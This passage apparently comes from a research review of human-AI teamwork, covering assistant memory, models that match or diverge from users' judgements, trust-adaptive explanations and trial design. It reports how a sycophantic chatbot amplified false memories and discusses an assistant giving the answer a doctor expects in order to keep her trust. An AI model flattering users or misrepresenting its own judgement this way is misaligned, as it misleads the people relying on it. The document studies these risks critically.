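HippoRAG started from names alone, so it lost much of the context of both the question and the documents. HippoRAG 2 matches the whole question to the extracted statements and adds the original documents to the network. It also uses a language model to discard irrelevant statements, a step the researchers compare to human recognition memory. On the three sets of questions that require combining documents, removing the original documents lowered the score from 87.1% to 81.0%, while removing the recognition step lowered it only to 86.4%. As with summaries, much of the improvement came from restoring the full text.

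These tests used documents such as Wikipedia articles and novels, so they don't show how well the method would remember weeks of conversation. Among newer work on conversations, *HeLa-Mem* (2026) borrows from Hebbian learning, the idea that connections strengthen between brain cells that are active together. *AgentMemBench* (2026) tests HippoRAG alongside five types of memory strategy, but *Back to Basics* (2026) left HippoRAG 2 out of its tests on one large set of conversations because it required too much computation. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) argues that plain search over the original text is stronger than researchers had thought. A designer should therefore try plain search first and add a network of links only if users' questions often depend on connecting separate conversations.

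### A human mechanism with better-than-human recall

People divide experience into episodes, often when something unexpected happens. Fountas, Benfeghoul and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs*, built a system called EM-LLM that divides text in a similar way. It starts a new episode when a word's surprisal, the measure of unexpectedness used in reading research, rises far enough above the average for recent words. For example, if recent words averaged a surprisal of 3 and the threshold was 1.5 above that, any word scoring over 4.5 could begin a new episode. The system then adjusts the boundaries so that each episode contains closely related text.

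To answer a question, EM-LLM retrieves the episodes most similar to it, along with the ones next to them. This too imitates people, who often follow one memory with another from about the same time. EM-LLM's episode boundaries also correlated with those people marked in podcast transcripts.

Yet EM-LLM could retrieve a password hidden in 10 million tokens, or several million words, which no person could do after one reading. In one set of tests, it also did better on most tasks than models that received the entire text. The mechanism borrowed from human memory improved the system's recall and so made it less human-like. A designer who wants an assistant to remember what its user forgets can therefore use such mechanisms freely, but a developer who wants a realistic simulated user can't assume they will make it forget as people do.

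### When to forget

Remembering more than the user is useful only if the memories are still true. Human-like fading weakens memories as they age or go unused, on the assumption that they are no longer needed. But a reaction to penicillin can matter after years without use, and a dose becomes wrong as soon as the doctor changes it. The recency score in *Generative Agents* would not reliably correct the dose either. The score is based on the time since a memory was last retrieved, so an outdated dose that the assistant had looked up every day would score almost as high as its replacement.

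Software can instead check each new fact against similar stored ones. A prompt in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* has the model decide whether to add the new fact, use it to update an old one, or change nothing. For a patient's dose, marking the old value as replaced would be safer than erasing it, because the doctor may later need to know when the dose changed. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) tests the ability to track such changes with questions that require facts from several conversations, including facts that are no longer valid.

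Privacy sometimes requires deleting a memory rather than just lowering its rank. If a patient asks the doctor to remove a remark about a family member, any summary that includes the remark must change too. *Forgetful but Faithful* (Alqithami, 2025) proposes a memory system that links each summary to its sources so that a deletion can reach both. The system also gives every memory a sensitivity score, which makes it less likely to keep private details when space is short.

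Users' expectations are harder to design for. A doctor may expect an assistant to remember a drug reaction indefinitely but be disturbed if it repeats a two-month-old complaint about a colleague. Alqithami argues that people tolerate forgetting better when it is predictable and reversible. This is plausible, but Alqithami did not test it with users.

### When random deletion scored best

Alqithami compared rules for deleting memories when an agent's memory is full. In 300 runs, fifteen simulated agents talked and pursued goals with 2,000 to 32,000 tokens of memory. The overall score weighted conversational coherence and the share of goals completed at 25% each, accuracy about social facts at 20%, and privacy and computational efficiency at 15% each.

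| What the software deleted | Overall score | Coherence | Goals completed | Cost efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random memories | 0.635 | 0.667 | 7.8% | 0.935 |
| The oldest memories | 0.602 | 0.529 | 6.1% | 0.941 |
| Those with the lowest priority | 0.601 | 0.604 | 7.1% | 0.825 |
| The least recently used | 0.590 | 0.501 | 5.8% | 0.887 |
| A mixture of age, summaries and priority | 0.589 | 0.590 | 6.9% | 0.730 |

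The paper's abstract contradicts these results by listing the mixed rule as the best, with a score of about 0.911. The results also omit a sixth rule, which replaces groups of memories with summaries.

Random deletion used less computation than the mixed rule, which accounted for about two thirds of its lead. Alqithami suggests that the mixed rule would rank higher if goals counted for more, but random deletion also completed more goals. It may have helped coherence by removing outdated memories that the agents would otherwise have kept retrieving.

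This result is a useful warning that an elaborate, human-inspired rule for forgetting can do worse than deleting memories at random. But it is a poor reason to delete a doctor's notes at random, because that would be as likely to remove a record of a penicillin reaction as a lunch order. The agents also completed fewer than 8% of their goals under every rule, and no people took part in the study.

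### Long histories and cooperation

Even accurate memories can make a partner behave worse. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same language model play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player always gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. The games ran for up to 500 rounds, and the researchers varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80.

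Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time with a history of two rounds and 20.6% with a history of 80. With no history, models mostly did not cooperate, so some memory helped. In the other 10 combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or higher across the history lengths tested.

The researchers suggest that one betrayal provokes another, and that models with a long record keep seeing both. When the researchers replaced the record with an equally long one full of cooperation, the models cooperated much more. Asking the models to decide without writing out their reasoning also often reduced the decline in cooperation. The decline therefore came more from what the models remembered and how they reasoned about it than from the amount of text. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by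 Ma and colleagues in which too long a memory reduced cooperation among people.

The experiment did not include human-AI teams. An assistant advising a doctor has little reason to retaliate, and the study doesn't show whether a long record of rejected advice would change how the assistant treats her. If the record did have that effect, the designer could keep it for audits but leave it out of the context window during ordinary work.

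### What to show the user

Transactive memory works only if the doctor knows what the assistant remembers. Alqithami proposes "privacy receipts", short reports of what the software has stored, summarised or deleted, and why. These would let the doctor correct a wrong entry and notice a missing one.

How an assistant presents a memory can also change what the user remembers. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. One group then went straight to a memory test. The others first answered 25 questions, five of them misleading, in an online survey or a conversation with one of two chatbots. One misleading question was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

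The first chatbot only asked the questions. The second used a language model that the researchers had told to agree with and reinforce each answer. If a participant confirmed there was a camera, this chatbot praised their attention to detail and added that the camera had probably recorded the car. The table shows how many of the five false details people remembered on average.

| Before the memory test | Same day | One week later |
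|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Survey | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Chatbot that only asked questions | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 1.82 | 1.84 |

People who used the agreeing chatbot formed more than three times as many false memories as people who answered no questions. A week later the difference was smaller, because the people who answered no questions had formed more false memories by then. The chatbot users were still more confident in theirs.

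The survey alone doubled the number of false memories, so the misleading questions explain part of the effect. The researchers had also told the second chatbot to agree, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary assistant would agree. But a sycophantic assistant might agree without being told to, and one with a faulty summary could introduce a false detail on its own.

If a person comes to remember an assistant's mistake as fact, the team could lose the advantage of having two different memories. Suppose the assistant's summary wrongly lists ibuprofen, rather than penicillin, as the cause of a patient's rash. If the doctor trusts the summary and comes to remember it that way, neither partner can correct the other. To reduce this risk, the assistant could ask an open question, such as "Which drug caused the rash?", and let the doctor answer before showing the original note with its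 date. If the answer and the note disagree, the doctor or the assistant can ask the patient.

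## Matching people in some cases and diverging in others

An assistant's answers, like its memory, can match people's in some cases and diverge in others. Amin and colleagues develop this idea in the most detail, by switching between a model that matches people and one that diverges from them.

### When people take advice

The proposal assumes a rule for how people use advice. When a person's confidence is above some threshold, they keep their own answer whatever the AI recommends. Otherwise, they follow the AI with a probability equal to the share of confident cases on which it agrees with them. Under this rule, if an assistant agrees with a doctor on 80% of the cases she feels sure about, she will follow it on 80% of the others. The evidence that agreement raises trust supports the idea that people follow an AI more often when it agrees with them more often, but the proposal assumes that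 the two percentages are equal.

The rule gives a formula for the team's accuracy:

team accuracy = p × C + (1 − p) × [r × M + (1 − r) × H]

Here p is the share of cases on which the person is confident. On those cases, C is the person's accuracy and r is how often the AI agrees with the person. On the cases where the person is unsure, M is the AI's accuracy and H is the person's.

Suppose a doctor is confident about half of her cases and right on 90% of those. She is right on 50% of the rest, so her accuracy without help is 70%.

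| Assistant | Agreement on confident cases | Accuracy on unsure cases | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverging model | 60% | 85% | 80.5% |
| Matching model | 95% | 70% | 79.5% |
| Each model where it fits | 95% | 85% | 86.6% |

The diverging model is better on the unsure cases, but the doctor ignores it in 40% of them. She nearly always listens to the matching model, but its advice is less useful. Switching between them combines her trust in the matching model with the diverging model's accuracy.

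The doctor never changes her answer on the cases where she is confident, so for those cases the formula includes the AI's agreement with her but not its accuracy. If the AI is right when she is confidently wrong, it therefore gains nothing and loses some of her trust.

### Why one model struggles to do both

Amin and colleagues illustrate the conflict with simulated college admissions. The evaluators are confident about privileged applicants, whose test scores predict success better than their grades do. They are less confident about underprivileged applicants, whose grades are the better predictor.

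Suppose an applicant has a test score of 0.4 and a grade average of 0.7, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and the pass mark is 0.5. In the first group, the test score is the better predictor, so it has a weight of 0.75 and the grade average has a weight of 0.25. The applicant would score 0.475 and fail. In the second group, the weights are reversed, so the same applicant would score 0.625 and pass. A model that is given only the test score and grade average must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

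The trade-off theorem applies when a developer adjusts a single model to agree more with people on cases where they are confident. If those adjustments also lower the model's accuracy on cases where people are unsure, the accuracy lost per extra unit of agreement eventually grows without limit. This is because, near the best possible match, each adjustment adds almost no agreement but still lowers accuracy on the unsure cases. The loss per unit is also larger when people's confident answers are less reliable.

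A second theorem sets a minimum gain from using two models. This minimum is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the person is confident on half of the cases and 0.09 when they are confident on 90%. A doctor who feels sure about nearly everything would therefore have much less to gain from switching.

The proofs cover only logistic regression, a simple method that weights each input and adds up the results, but similar gains appeared in simulations with four other kinds of model. Part of the pair's advantage in the simulations came from extra information, because the pair was given each applicant's group while the single model was given only scores and grades. A single language model that could tell the two kinds of case apart might play both roles, so the theorems support treating the cases differently more strongly than they support training two models.

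### Choosing which answer to show

An assistant usually can't observe how confident its user is, so Amin and colleagues show the answer of whichever model is more confident. The matching model's confidence score estimates the chance that it has predicted the person's answer, while the diverging model's score estimates the chance that its answer is right.

Suppose the matching model is 90% sure that the doctor will diagnose the lymphoma patient with Kaposi sarcoma, and the diverging model is 75% sure that the patient has lymphoma. The doctor will see the matching model's answer, Kaposi sarcoma. If the matching model were only 55% sure of what she would say, she would see the diverging model's answer, lymphoma.

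Amin and colleagues prove that this shortcut costs the team at most a small amount of accuracy, ε, compared with software that knows when the person is confident. The proof requires three conditions:

1. Each model's confidence is accurate to within ε.
2. The matching model is the more confident of the two on every case where the person is confident.
3. When the shortcut picks the matching model for an unsure case, that model is at most ε less likely to be right than the other.

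The second condition may be hard to meet with a strong diverging model. Such a model could assign 99% probability to its answer on an easy case, and no program is likely to predict a particular doctor's answer with that much confidence. The shortcut would then show the diverging model's answer on cases where the design calls for agreement.

### The image-classification test

Amin and colleagues tested the method on photographs of five everyday objects, such as petrol pumps and parachutes, and five dog breeds. People are usually accurate and confident about the objects but confuse the breeds. People working alone were right 65.1% of the time.

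| Model giving advice | Model alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (trained for its own accuracy) | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Matching | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Diverging | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for team accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switching, using the person's confidence | 80.4% | 74.7% |
| Switching, using the models' confidence | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The team with the matching model did worse than people working alone. The simulated people came to trust the model on the objects, then followed its poor advice about dogs. Switching between matching and diverging gave the best team result by about four percentage points, and the shortcut did as well as software that had access to people's confidence levels.

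The experiment used simulated people, so no real person received advice. The researchers collected 4,644 labels for 500 of the photographs and used them to simulate the mistakes people would make on the rest. They estimated confidence from how often people agreed with one another. They assumed that the simulated people followed the reliance rule, which the method was designed for. The results therefore show that the method works if people follow this rule, but the experiment did not test whether real people do.

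The comparison with the standard model is also less fair than it looks. The researchers stopped training when a model reached roughly human accuracy, so that people would have something to contribute. Each of the two specialists stayed near that level, but together they reached 82.6% because they were good at different parts of the task. A standard model trained to 82.6% might have helped the team as much. All the models started from a network trained on ImageNet, the photograph collection the researchers drew the test from, so they could probably have gone well beyond 65%.

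The switching pair was more accurate alone than with its simulated users, so it did not achieve complementarity. Where software could make the decision alone, removing the person would have improved accuracy. This is likely to be common with stronger models. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compares people and AI on several datasets and finds relatively few cases where people could correct the AI's errors. It also describes these as the cases where human judgement is hardest to replace. An assistant that won its user's trust by agreeing might make the user less likely to correct those errors.

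### Earning trust by repeating mistakes

The matching model learns from people's answers instead of the correct ones, so it copies their confident mistakes. In the worked example, the doctor is confidently wrong on 5 cases in every 100. A model that agrees with her on 95% of her confident cases must agree with at least half of those mistakes. She will probably take each agreement as confirmation.

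Even if nothing would have changed her mind, as Amin and colleagues assume, the trust the assistant earns by matching her judgment isn't based on evidence that it is good at the cases where she will need its help. The matching model in the image test is an example of how such trust can go wrong.

Using a matching model and a diverging model together also raises a question of honesty. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) study assistants that respond to how much a user trusts them. They ask developers to tell users about this and not to misrepresent what the AI believes. A doctor who asks for a diagnosis will take the reply as the assistant's best judgement of what is wrong with the patient, but it may be the assistant's best guess at what she already thinks. If the diverging model favours lymphoma and the assistant answers "Kaposi sarcoma" to keep her trust, it misleads her,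 even though a pair of models arguably has no single belief to misrepresent.

The assistant could avoid this by labelling the answer, for example by writing that most doctors would diagnose Kaposi sarcoma here. That would be honest, but people might not trust the answer as much, because the assistant wouldn't be saying whether those doctors are right.

Using an honest model instead of switching may lower team accuracy only slightly. Suppose a single model always gives its best answer and is right on all of the doctor's confident cases. It will agree with her on 90% of them, because that is how often she is right. If it is also 85% accurate on the unsure cases, the formula gives a team accuracy of 85.8%, compared with 86.6% for switching. Team accuracy is still about 85% if the model is right on only 95% of the confident cases, assuming the questions are yes-or-no and its errors are unrelated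 to hers.

The honest model could also correct the doctor when she is sure and wrong, which the formula rules out. With the model that is always right on those cases, the team would overtake the switching pair if she accepted only about one in six of its corrections. People may well accept that many. Confident teams in the quiz tournaments usually accepted corrections, unless an AI repeated their mistake. Quiz players may be more open to correction than a busy specialist, but the assumption that confident people never change their minds is clearly too strong.

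### Keeping the judgement and changing the explanation

An assistant can reach its own judgement and explain it in terms the doctor would use, rather than change its answer to suit her. In the lymphoma case, it could start from her reasoning by agreeing that the two drugs suggest a weak immune system, then support its different diagnosis by pointing out that chemotherapy is another common reason to prescribe them.

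In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people want this kind of adviser. They used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. For instance, someone who cares most about family might ask whether to take a promotion or keep more time for their children. The first adviser recommended family time because being present matters. The second also recommended family time, but because it would leave the person free for a bigger offer later. The third recommended the promotion because the money would support the children in the long run.

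When choosing whom to ask for advice, participants most often picked the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite of what their values favoured. They chose it in 40% of selections, 10.1 percentage points more often than the adviser that shared only their decision and 8.3 points more often than the one that shared both. This suggests that an assistant can disagree with people without putting them off if it argues from what they care about.

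The preference weakened when participants imagined giving the advisers new tasks, and they then had no consistent favourite. They also rejected all three advisers more often as the AI's role grew, from 12% of choices when the task was to give advice to 38% when the adviser would act on their behalf. The dilemmas had no right answers, so the study doesn't show whether shared reasons help people accept a correction. The researchers also inferred from the questionnaire which decision each person would favour, so some participants may have agreed with the adviser meant to oppose them.

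Whether explanations improve decisions seems to depend on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compares several kinds of support on visual pattern puzzles and on logic problems from the US law school admission test. On the logic problems, people were most accurate and recovered from errors most often when they saw explanations written by a language model, which outperformed explanations written by experts. On the visual puzzles, the language model's explanations helped no more than the AI's answer alone. A person can check a verbal argument step by step, but a description of a pattern may be harder to check than the pattern itself.

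An explanation in familiar terms can also be used to persuade. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) finds that explanations designed to persuade did not seem to improve people's decisions. Of 80 participants who saw only the AI's prediction, 24 were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with a neutral explanation and lower with explanations that varied in persuasiveness. This analysis was exploratory, but it is consistent with the view that an explanation should help the doctor find the flaw in a wrong diagnosis as well as accept a right one.

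The assistant might also match the user in how it expresses confidence. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that people predicting yes-or-no outcomes can learn the best way to use an AI more efficiently if its confidence is perfectly aligned with their confidence in their own predictions. The result is theoretical and perfect alignment is a demanding condition, but it shows that a designer can look for similarity in something other than the answer.

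### Adapting to the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason also change what accompanies the AI's answer without changing the answer itself. In their experiments, people answered 30 questions. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Some participants were laypeople answering school science questions, and others were doctors diagnosing patients from lists of symptoms. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control how often it was right.

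Trust strongly affected how participants used the next piece of advice. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers then gave participants a short explanation supporting the AI's answer whenever their trust was below 5, and one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong whenever it was above 8. They measured the effect by adding the rate of over-reliance to the rate of under-reliance, counting only questions on which the person and the AI initially disagreed. When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced this total by 9% to 38%, depending on the task. When trust was high, reasons for doubt reduced it by 19% to 36%.

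Showing an explanation every time was less useful. Doctors became less accurate when they saw supporting explanations in every case, so timing mattered as well as content. Making people wait ten seconds before a final decision also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. Telling people with low trust that the AI was "thinking" for ten seconds did not help, and it was dishonest by the researchers' own standard because the AI was doing no extra reasoning.

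A smaller test used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 30 people in each group. The model worked through each question ten times and recommended its most common answer. If a participant's trust was low, they saw one of the model's arguments for that answer. If their trust was high, they saw an argument for the other answer if the model had produced one.

| Questions on which person and model first disagreed | Same advice throughout | Advice adapted to trust |
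|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |

This is more honest than switching answers, because the recommendation never depends on what the user wants to hear. But it is still selective, since a doubtful user sees only arguments for the recommendation and a trusting user sees only arguments against it. Letting users open the other argument would reduce this concern, as would telling them why they were shown the one they see.

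An assistant would also need to know how much its user trusts it. The researchers asked after every question, which would soon annoy a doctor. When they instead tried to estimate trust from session records, the best method's estimates correlated with people's ratings at only 0.51, and every method was poor at spotting moments of high or low trust. Fixed trust thresholds can also be wrong, because a doctor who rates her trust at 9 may be right to do so if the assistant is much more accurate than she is.

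The results provide little evidence about errors that the person and the AI share. The analysis left out questions on which they agreed from the start, since people almost always kept their answer on those. A trusting user who sees reasons for doubt might reconsider a shared mistake, but these experiments didn't measure how often this happens. Adapting to trust is therefore a way to get more from a model whose errors already differ from the user's.

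Some decisions have no right answer by which to judge trust in an AI. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) describes a hiker who reaches a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI tool correctly identifies the shorter path, but that path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips in the rain and is hurt. The hiker could trust the tool about distance but had asked the wrong question. Similarly, a doctor choosing between a harsh treatment and a gentler one may need the right amount of trust in a recommendation less than she needs help working out what the patient wants. If she overlooks this, an assistant that matches her view of the problem would be just as likely to overlook it.

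### Is a halfway design the worst choice?

A study of image-recognition models gives one reason to be cautious about building a moderately human-like model as a compromise between matching and diverging. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, measured how closely the representations of 491 models align with people's, using more than 425,000 human judgements of how similar pairs of images are. They then tested how well each model learned new categories from 1 to 80 labelled examples. The models most like people did best, and those least like people did better than those in the middle.

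Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted this from information theory. Imagine a teacher describing a new object to a student by answering questions such as "Is it more like a cat or a chair?" If the student's way of seeing things reverses a fraction ε of the answers, each answer carries this much useful information, in bits:

1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

| Answers reversed | Useful information per answer | Answers needed for one bit |
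|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |

A student who reverses 90% of the answers can learn to flip them all back and will then be wrong only 10% of the time. If the student reverses 50% of them, they can't tell which ones to flip.

The same pattern appeared when the models had to recognise familiar objects in black-and-white sketches. When models were ranked by one measure of alignment, the five most human-like averaged 48.1% on the sketches, the five nearest the average 26.9%, and the five least human-like 38.1%. But alignment explained only about 20% of the variation in how well models learned from a single example, and the relationship was weaker for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs used to measure alignment. The theory also may not fully explain why the least human-like models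 did well. All the BEiT models had very low alignment and learned new categories well, so their design may be responsible.

The study is about how well vision models learn by themselves. It doesn't test language models, shared errors or decisions made with a person, so it can't show that a halfway assistant would make a bad partner. The reliance rule suggests it wouldn't, because in the worked example a model halfway between the two extremes, with 77.5% agreement and 77.5% accuracy on unsure cases, gives a team accuracy of 80.7%, slightly better than either. In the image test, the single model trained for team accuracy also did better than either specialist used alone.

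The U-shaped result is still a good reason to test a halfway design before assuming it offers half of each benefit. A moderately human-like model could repeat enough of the doctor's mistakes to be a poor check on her, while making enough strange ones that she can't predict where it will fail.

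## Testing the choice with real users

Amin and colleagues tested their switching design on simulated people who followed an assumed rule for taking advice. A designer has to run a trial to find out whether real doctors decide better with a matching assistant or a diverging one.

### Four arms

The trial needs four arms: doctors alone, the models alone, doctors with a matching model, and doctors with a diverging model that is equally accurate. The researchers assign doctors to arms at random and give everyone the same written cases. The cases should come from past patients whose diagnoses later tests confirmed, so that no current patient depends on advice the researchers know to be wrong.

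Each doctor writes down a diagnosis, sees the model's advice, and then gives a final answer. Doctors in the first arm instead look at each case again without advice, because people sometimes change their minds unprompted. Writing an answer first may make doctors more careful than they would be on a busy ward, so the trial could make both assistants look safer than they are.

The cases fall into three blocks. In the first, doctors learn the right diagnosis after each case, so they can discover where the model fails. In the second, they get advice but no feedback. In the third, they work without the model, which shows what they have learned from it. Vicente and Matute found that people kept making an AI's errors after they no longer had its help, but the lasting effect can also be good. In the cancer-diagnosis experiment in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people who had practised with a predictive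 AI were right 71.0% of the time when they later worked without it, compared with 67.8% for people who never had it.

### What to measure

Team accuracy, the share of final answers that are right, shows which design did better but not why. The explanation lies in how often doctors accept the model's advice when it would correct their mistake (g) and how often they accept it when it would change a right answer to a wrong one (w). Under-reliance is 1 − g, and over-reliance is w.

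Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and doctors reconsider only when the model disagrees with them. Let H be the doctors' accuracy alone, M the model's accuracy, and c the share of questions on which the doctor is right at first and the model is wrong. The share on which the model is right and the doctor is wrong must then be c + M − H, so:

team accuracy = H + g × (c + M − H) − w × c = H + g × (M − H) + (g − w) × c

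A diverging model has a larger c than a matching model of the same accuracy. It therefore gives more right answers on the cases the doctor got wrong, and exactly as many more wrong answers on the cases she got right. In the table, both models are right 80% of the time and the doctors are right 70% of the time. The matching model shares 15 of the doctors' 30 errors per 100 cases, and the diverging model shares 3.

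| Model | c | Right corrections accepted (g) | Wrong corrections accepted (w) | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 5% | 70% | 50% | 78.0% |
| Diverging | 17% | 60% | 40% | 79.4% |
| Matching | 5% | 70% | 70% | 77.0% |
| Diverging | 17% | 60% | 60% | 76.0% |

In the first two rows, doctors can partly tell good corrections from bad ones, and the team with the diverging model scores higher even though doctors accept its advice less often. In the last two rows, doctors can't tell good corrections from bad, so the last term of the formula is zero and their extra trust in the matching model decides the result. The trial therefore mostly tests whether doctors can judge a disagreement. It also needs an arm in which the model works alone, because none of the four teams reaches the 80% that either model would score by itself.

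The researchers should also report the doctors' final accuracy separately for cases the model got right and cases it got wrong. These figures are easy to misread because the two models fail on different cases. Without any advice, the doctors in this example would be right on 5 of the 20 cases the matching model misses (25%) and on 17 of the 20 cases the diverging model misses (85%). The diverging model would therefore look much safer on this measure even if the doctors never read its advice. The researchers should compare each figure with the accuracy of unassisted doctors on the same cases.

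Time per case matters because a small gain in accuracy may not justify doubling the length of a consultation. Jain (2025), in *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking*, recommends measuring the time and mental effort that people spend checking and correcting an assistant. Researchers should ask users about trust separately from measuring whether they follow the model, since a doctor may say she distrusts a model and still follow it.

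### Why equal accuracy is needed and hard to arrange

If the diverging model is also more accurate, the trial cannot show whether a better result came from different errors or from fewer errors. But the two models will rarely be equally accurate, because training a model to reproduce people's answers pulls its accuracy towards theirs.

Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, got around this by writing the advice themselves. In one task, people judged from a photograph whether someone was over 21. The researchers first had about 100 people judge 50 faces to find out which were hard. They then created three advisers, each exactly 76% accurate, by reversing 24% of the correct answers. The human-like adviser was wrong about the faces people most often got wrong, the "anti human-like" adviser was wrong about those people most often got right,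 and the third was wrong about faces chosen at random.

Reversing answers works less well for a language model, which also gives reasons. Researchers could instruct a model to argue for a chosen answer, but an argument for an error that no doctor would make may sound absurd, while one for a common error will sound familiar. The advisers would then differ in how persuasive they are as well as in which cases they get wrong. Reversing answers also copies the pattern of human errors but not the reasoning that produces them.

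Another way to equalise the two models' accuracy is to choose the cases. Suppose the diverging model is right on 800 of 1,000 cases and the matching model on 740. Both are right on 660, only the diverging model is right on 140, and only the matching model is right on 80. Removing 60 of the 140 at random leaves 940 cases, and each model is right on 740 of them, or 78.7%. However, the matching model is wrong on all 60 removed cases, so the trial hides part of its weakness. A fifth arm, using the most accurate model available and all the cases, would show whether either specialised design is worth building.

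Very accurate models make the comparison even harder, because doctors would have to work through hundreds of cases to see enough errors.

### What earlier experiments lead a designer to expect

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, a difference in scores divided by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that the team scored 2.3 points lower. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they repeated the analysis for generative AI, using studies from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set.

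| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Team and people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team and the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both analyses, AI helped people, but the team did worse on average than the better partner alone. The confidence intervals in the second row overlap widely, so the figures don't show that teams have become worse.

In the 2024 analysis, team performance depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the team beat both partners (+0.46), but when the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). One of the experiments kept the AI's accuracy, the interface and the pool of participants the same across several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI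 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, which would mean that g and w in the formula above are further apart for them. If so, a diverging model will help experts more than novices.

Two findings suggest that the average is provisional. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among its studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the original 74 papers and found that most of the experiments had left out features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether they had been right. Explanations were associated with team gains when paired with this feedback and with losses when given without it. The studies being compared also differed in other ways, but the results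 support giving doctors a practice block with feedback.

AI agents found the papers and extracted the results behind the 2026 figures. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, and they warn that the agents may have missed studies or misread experimental designs. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed a comparison with the AI alone, so most of these experiments could not have shown whether the team did worse than the AI would have by itself.

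### How much of the possible gain people and models achieve

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured both the available gain and the gain that people and software achieved. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, most of them about checking AI systems. Some were about whether an AI agent's plan was safe or whether a model was lying, and others tested facts or reasoning. The researchers chose question sets on which models still made many mistakes.

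Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. These committees were right on 62.5% of questions, and a Claude Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. The table shows how the committees' and the model's answers overlapped, as shares of all questions.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
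| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Oracle accuracy, the share of questions that the person, the model or both answered correctly, was 78.0%, nearly 13 points above the model alone. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on about 13% of questions instead of 22%, and oracle accuracy would have been 87%. People still complemented the model better than a second model did. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41 on the held-out test questions, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and a Gemini model.

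The researchers then tried two ways of helping people. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short reason, without showing how confident it was. In the second, Gemini split the question into parts, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The table compares people with and without help, and separates the questions the helping model got right on its own from those it got wrong.

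| Questions | People alone | People with help |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | about 76% | about 84% |
| Sonnet wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| All, with Sonnet's candidate answers | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Gemini right | about 78% | about 89% |
| Gemini wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| All, with Gemini's subtasks | 62.5% | 64.5% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people with help corrected far fewer of the model's errors, and their own errors became more like the model's. With Sonnet's candidates, oracle accuracy fell from 78.0% to about 72.4%, so the help removed nearly half of the available gain. Even if a model starts out different from its users, the way an interface presents its answers can remove that advantage.

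Showing alternatives did not prevent this. On one set of questions about lying, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another on its list was right, people who used the list chose the right one only 11% of the time. Gemini's subtasks often left people little to do. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts.

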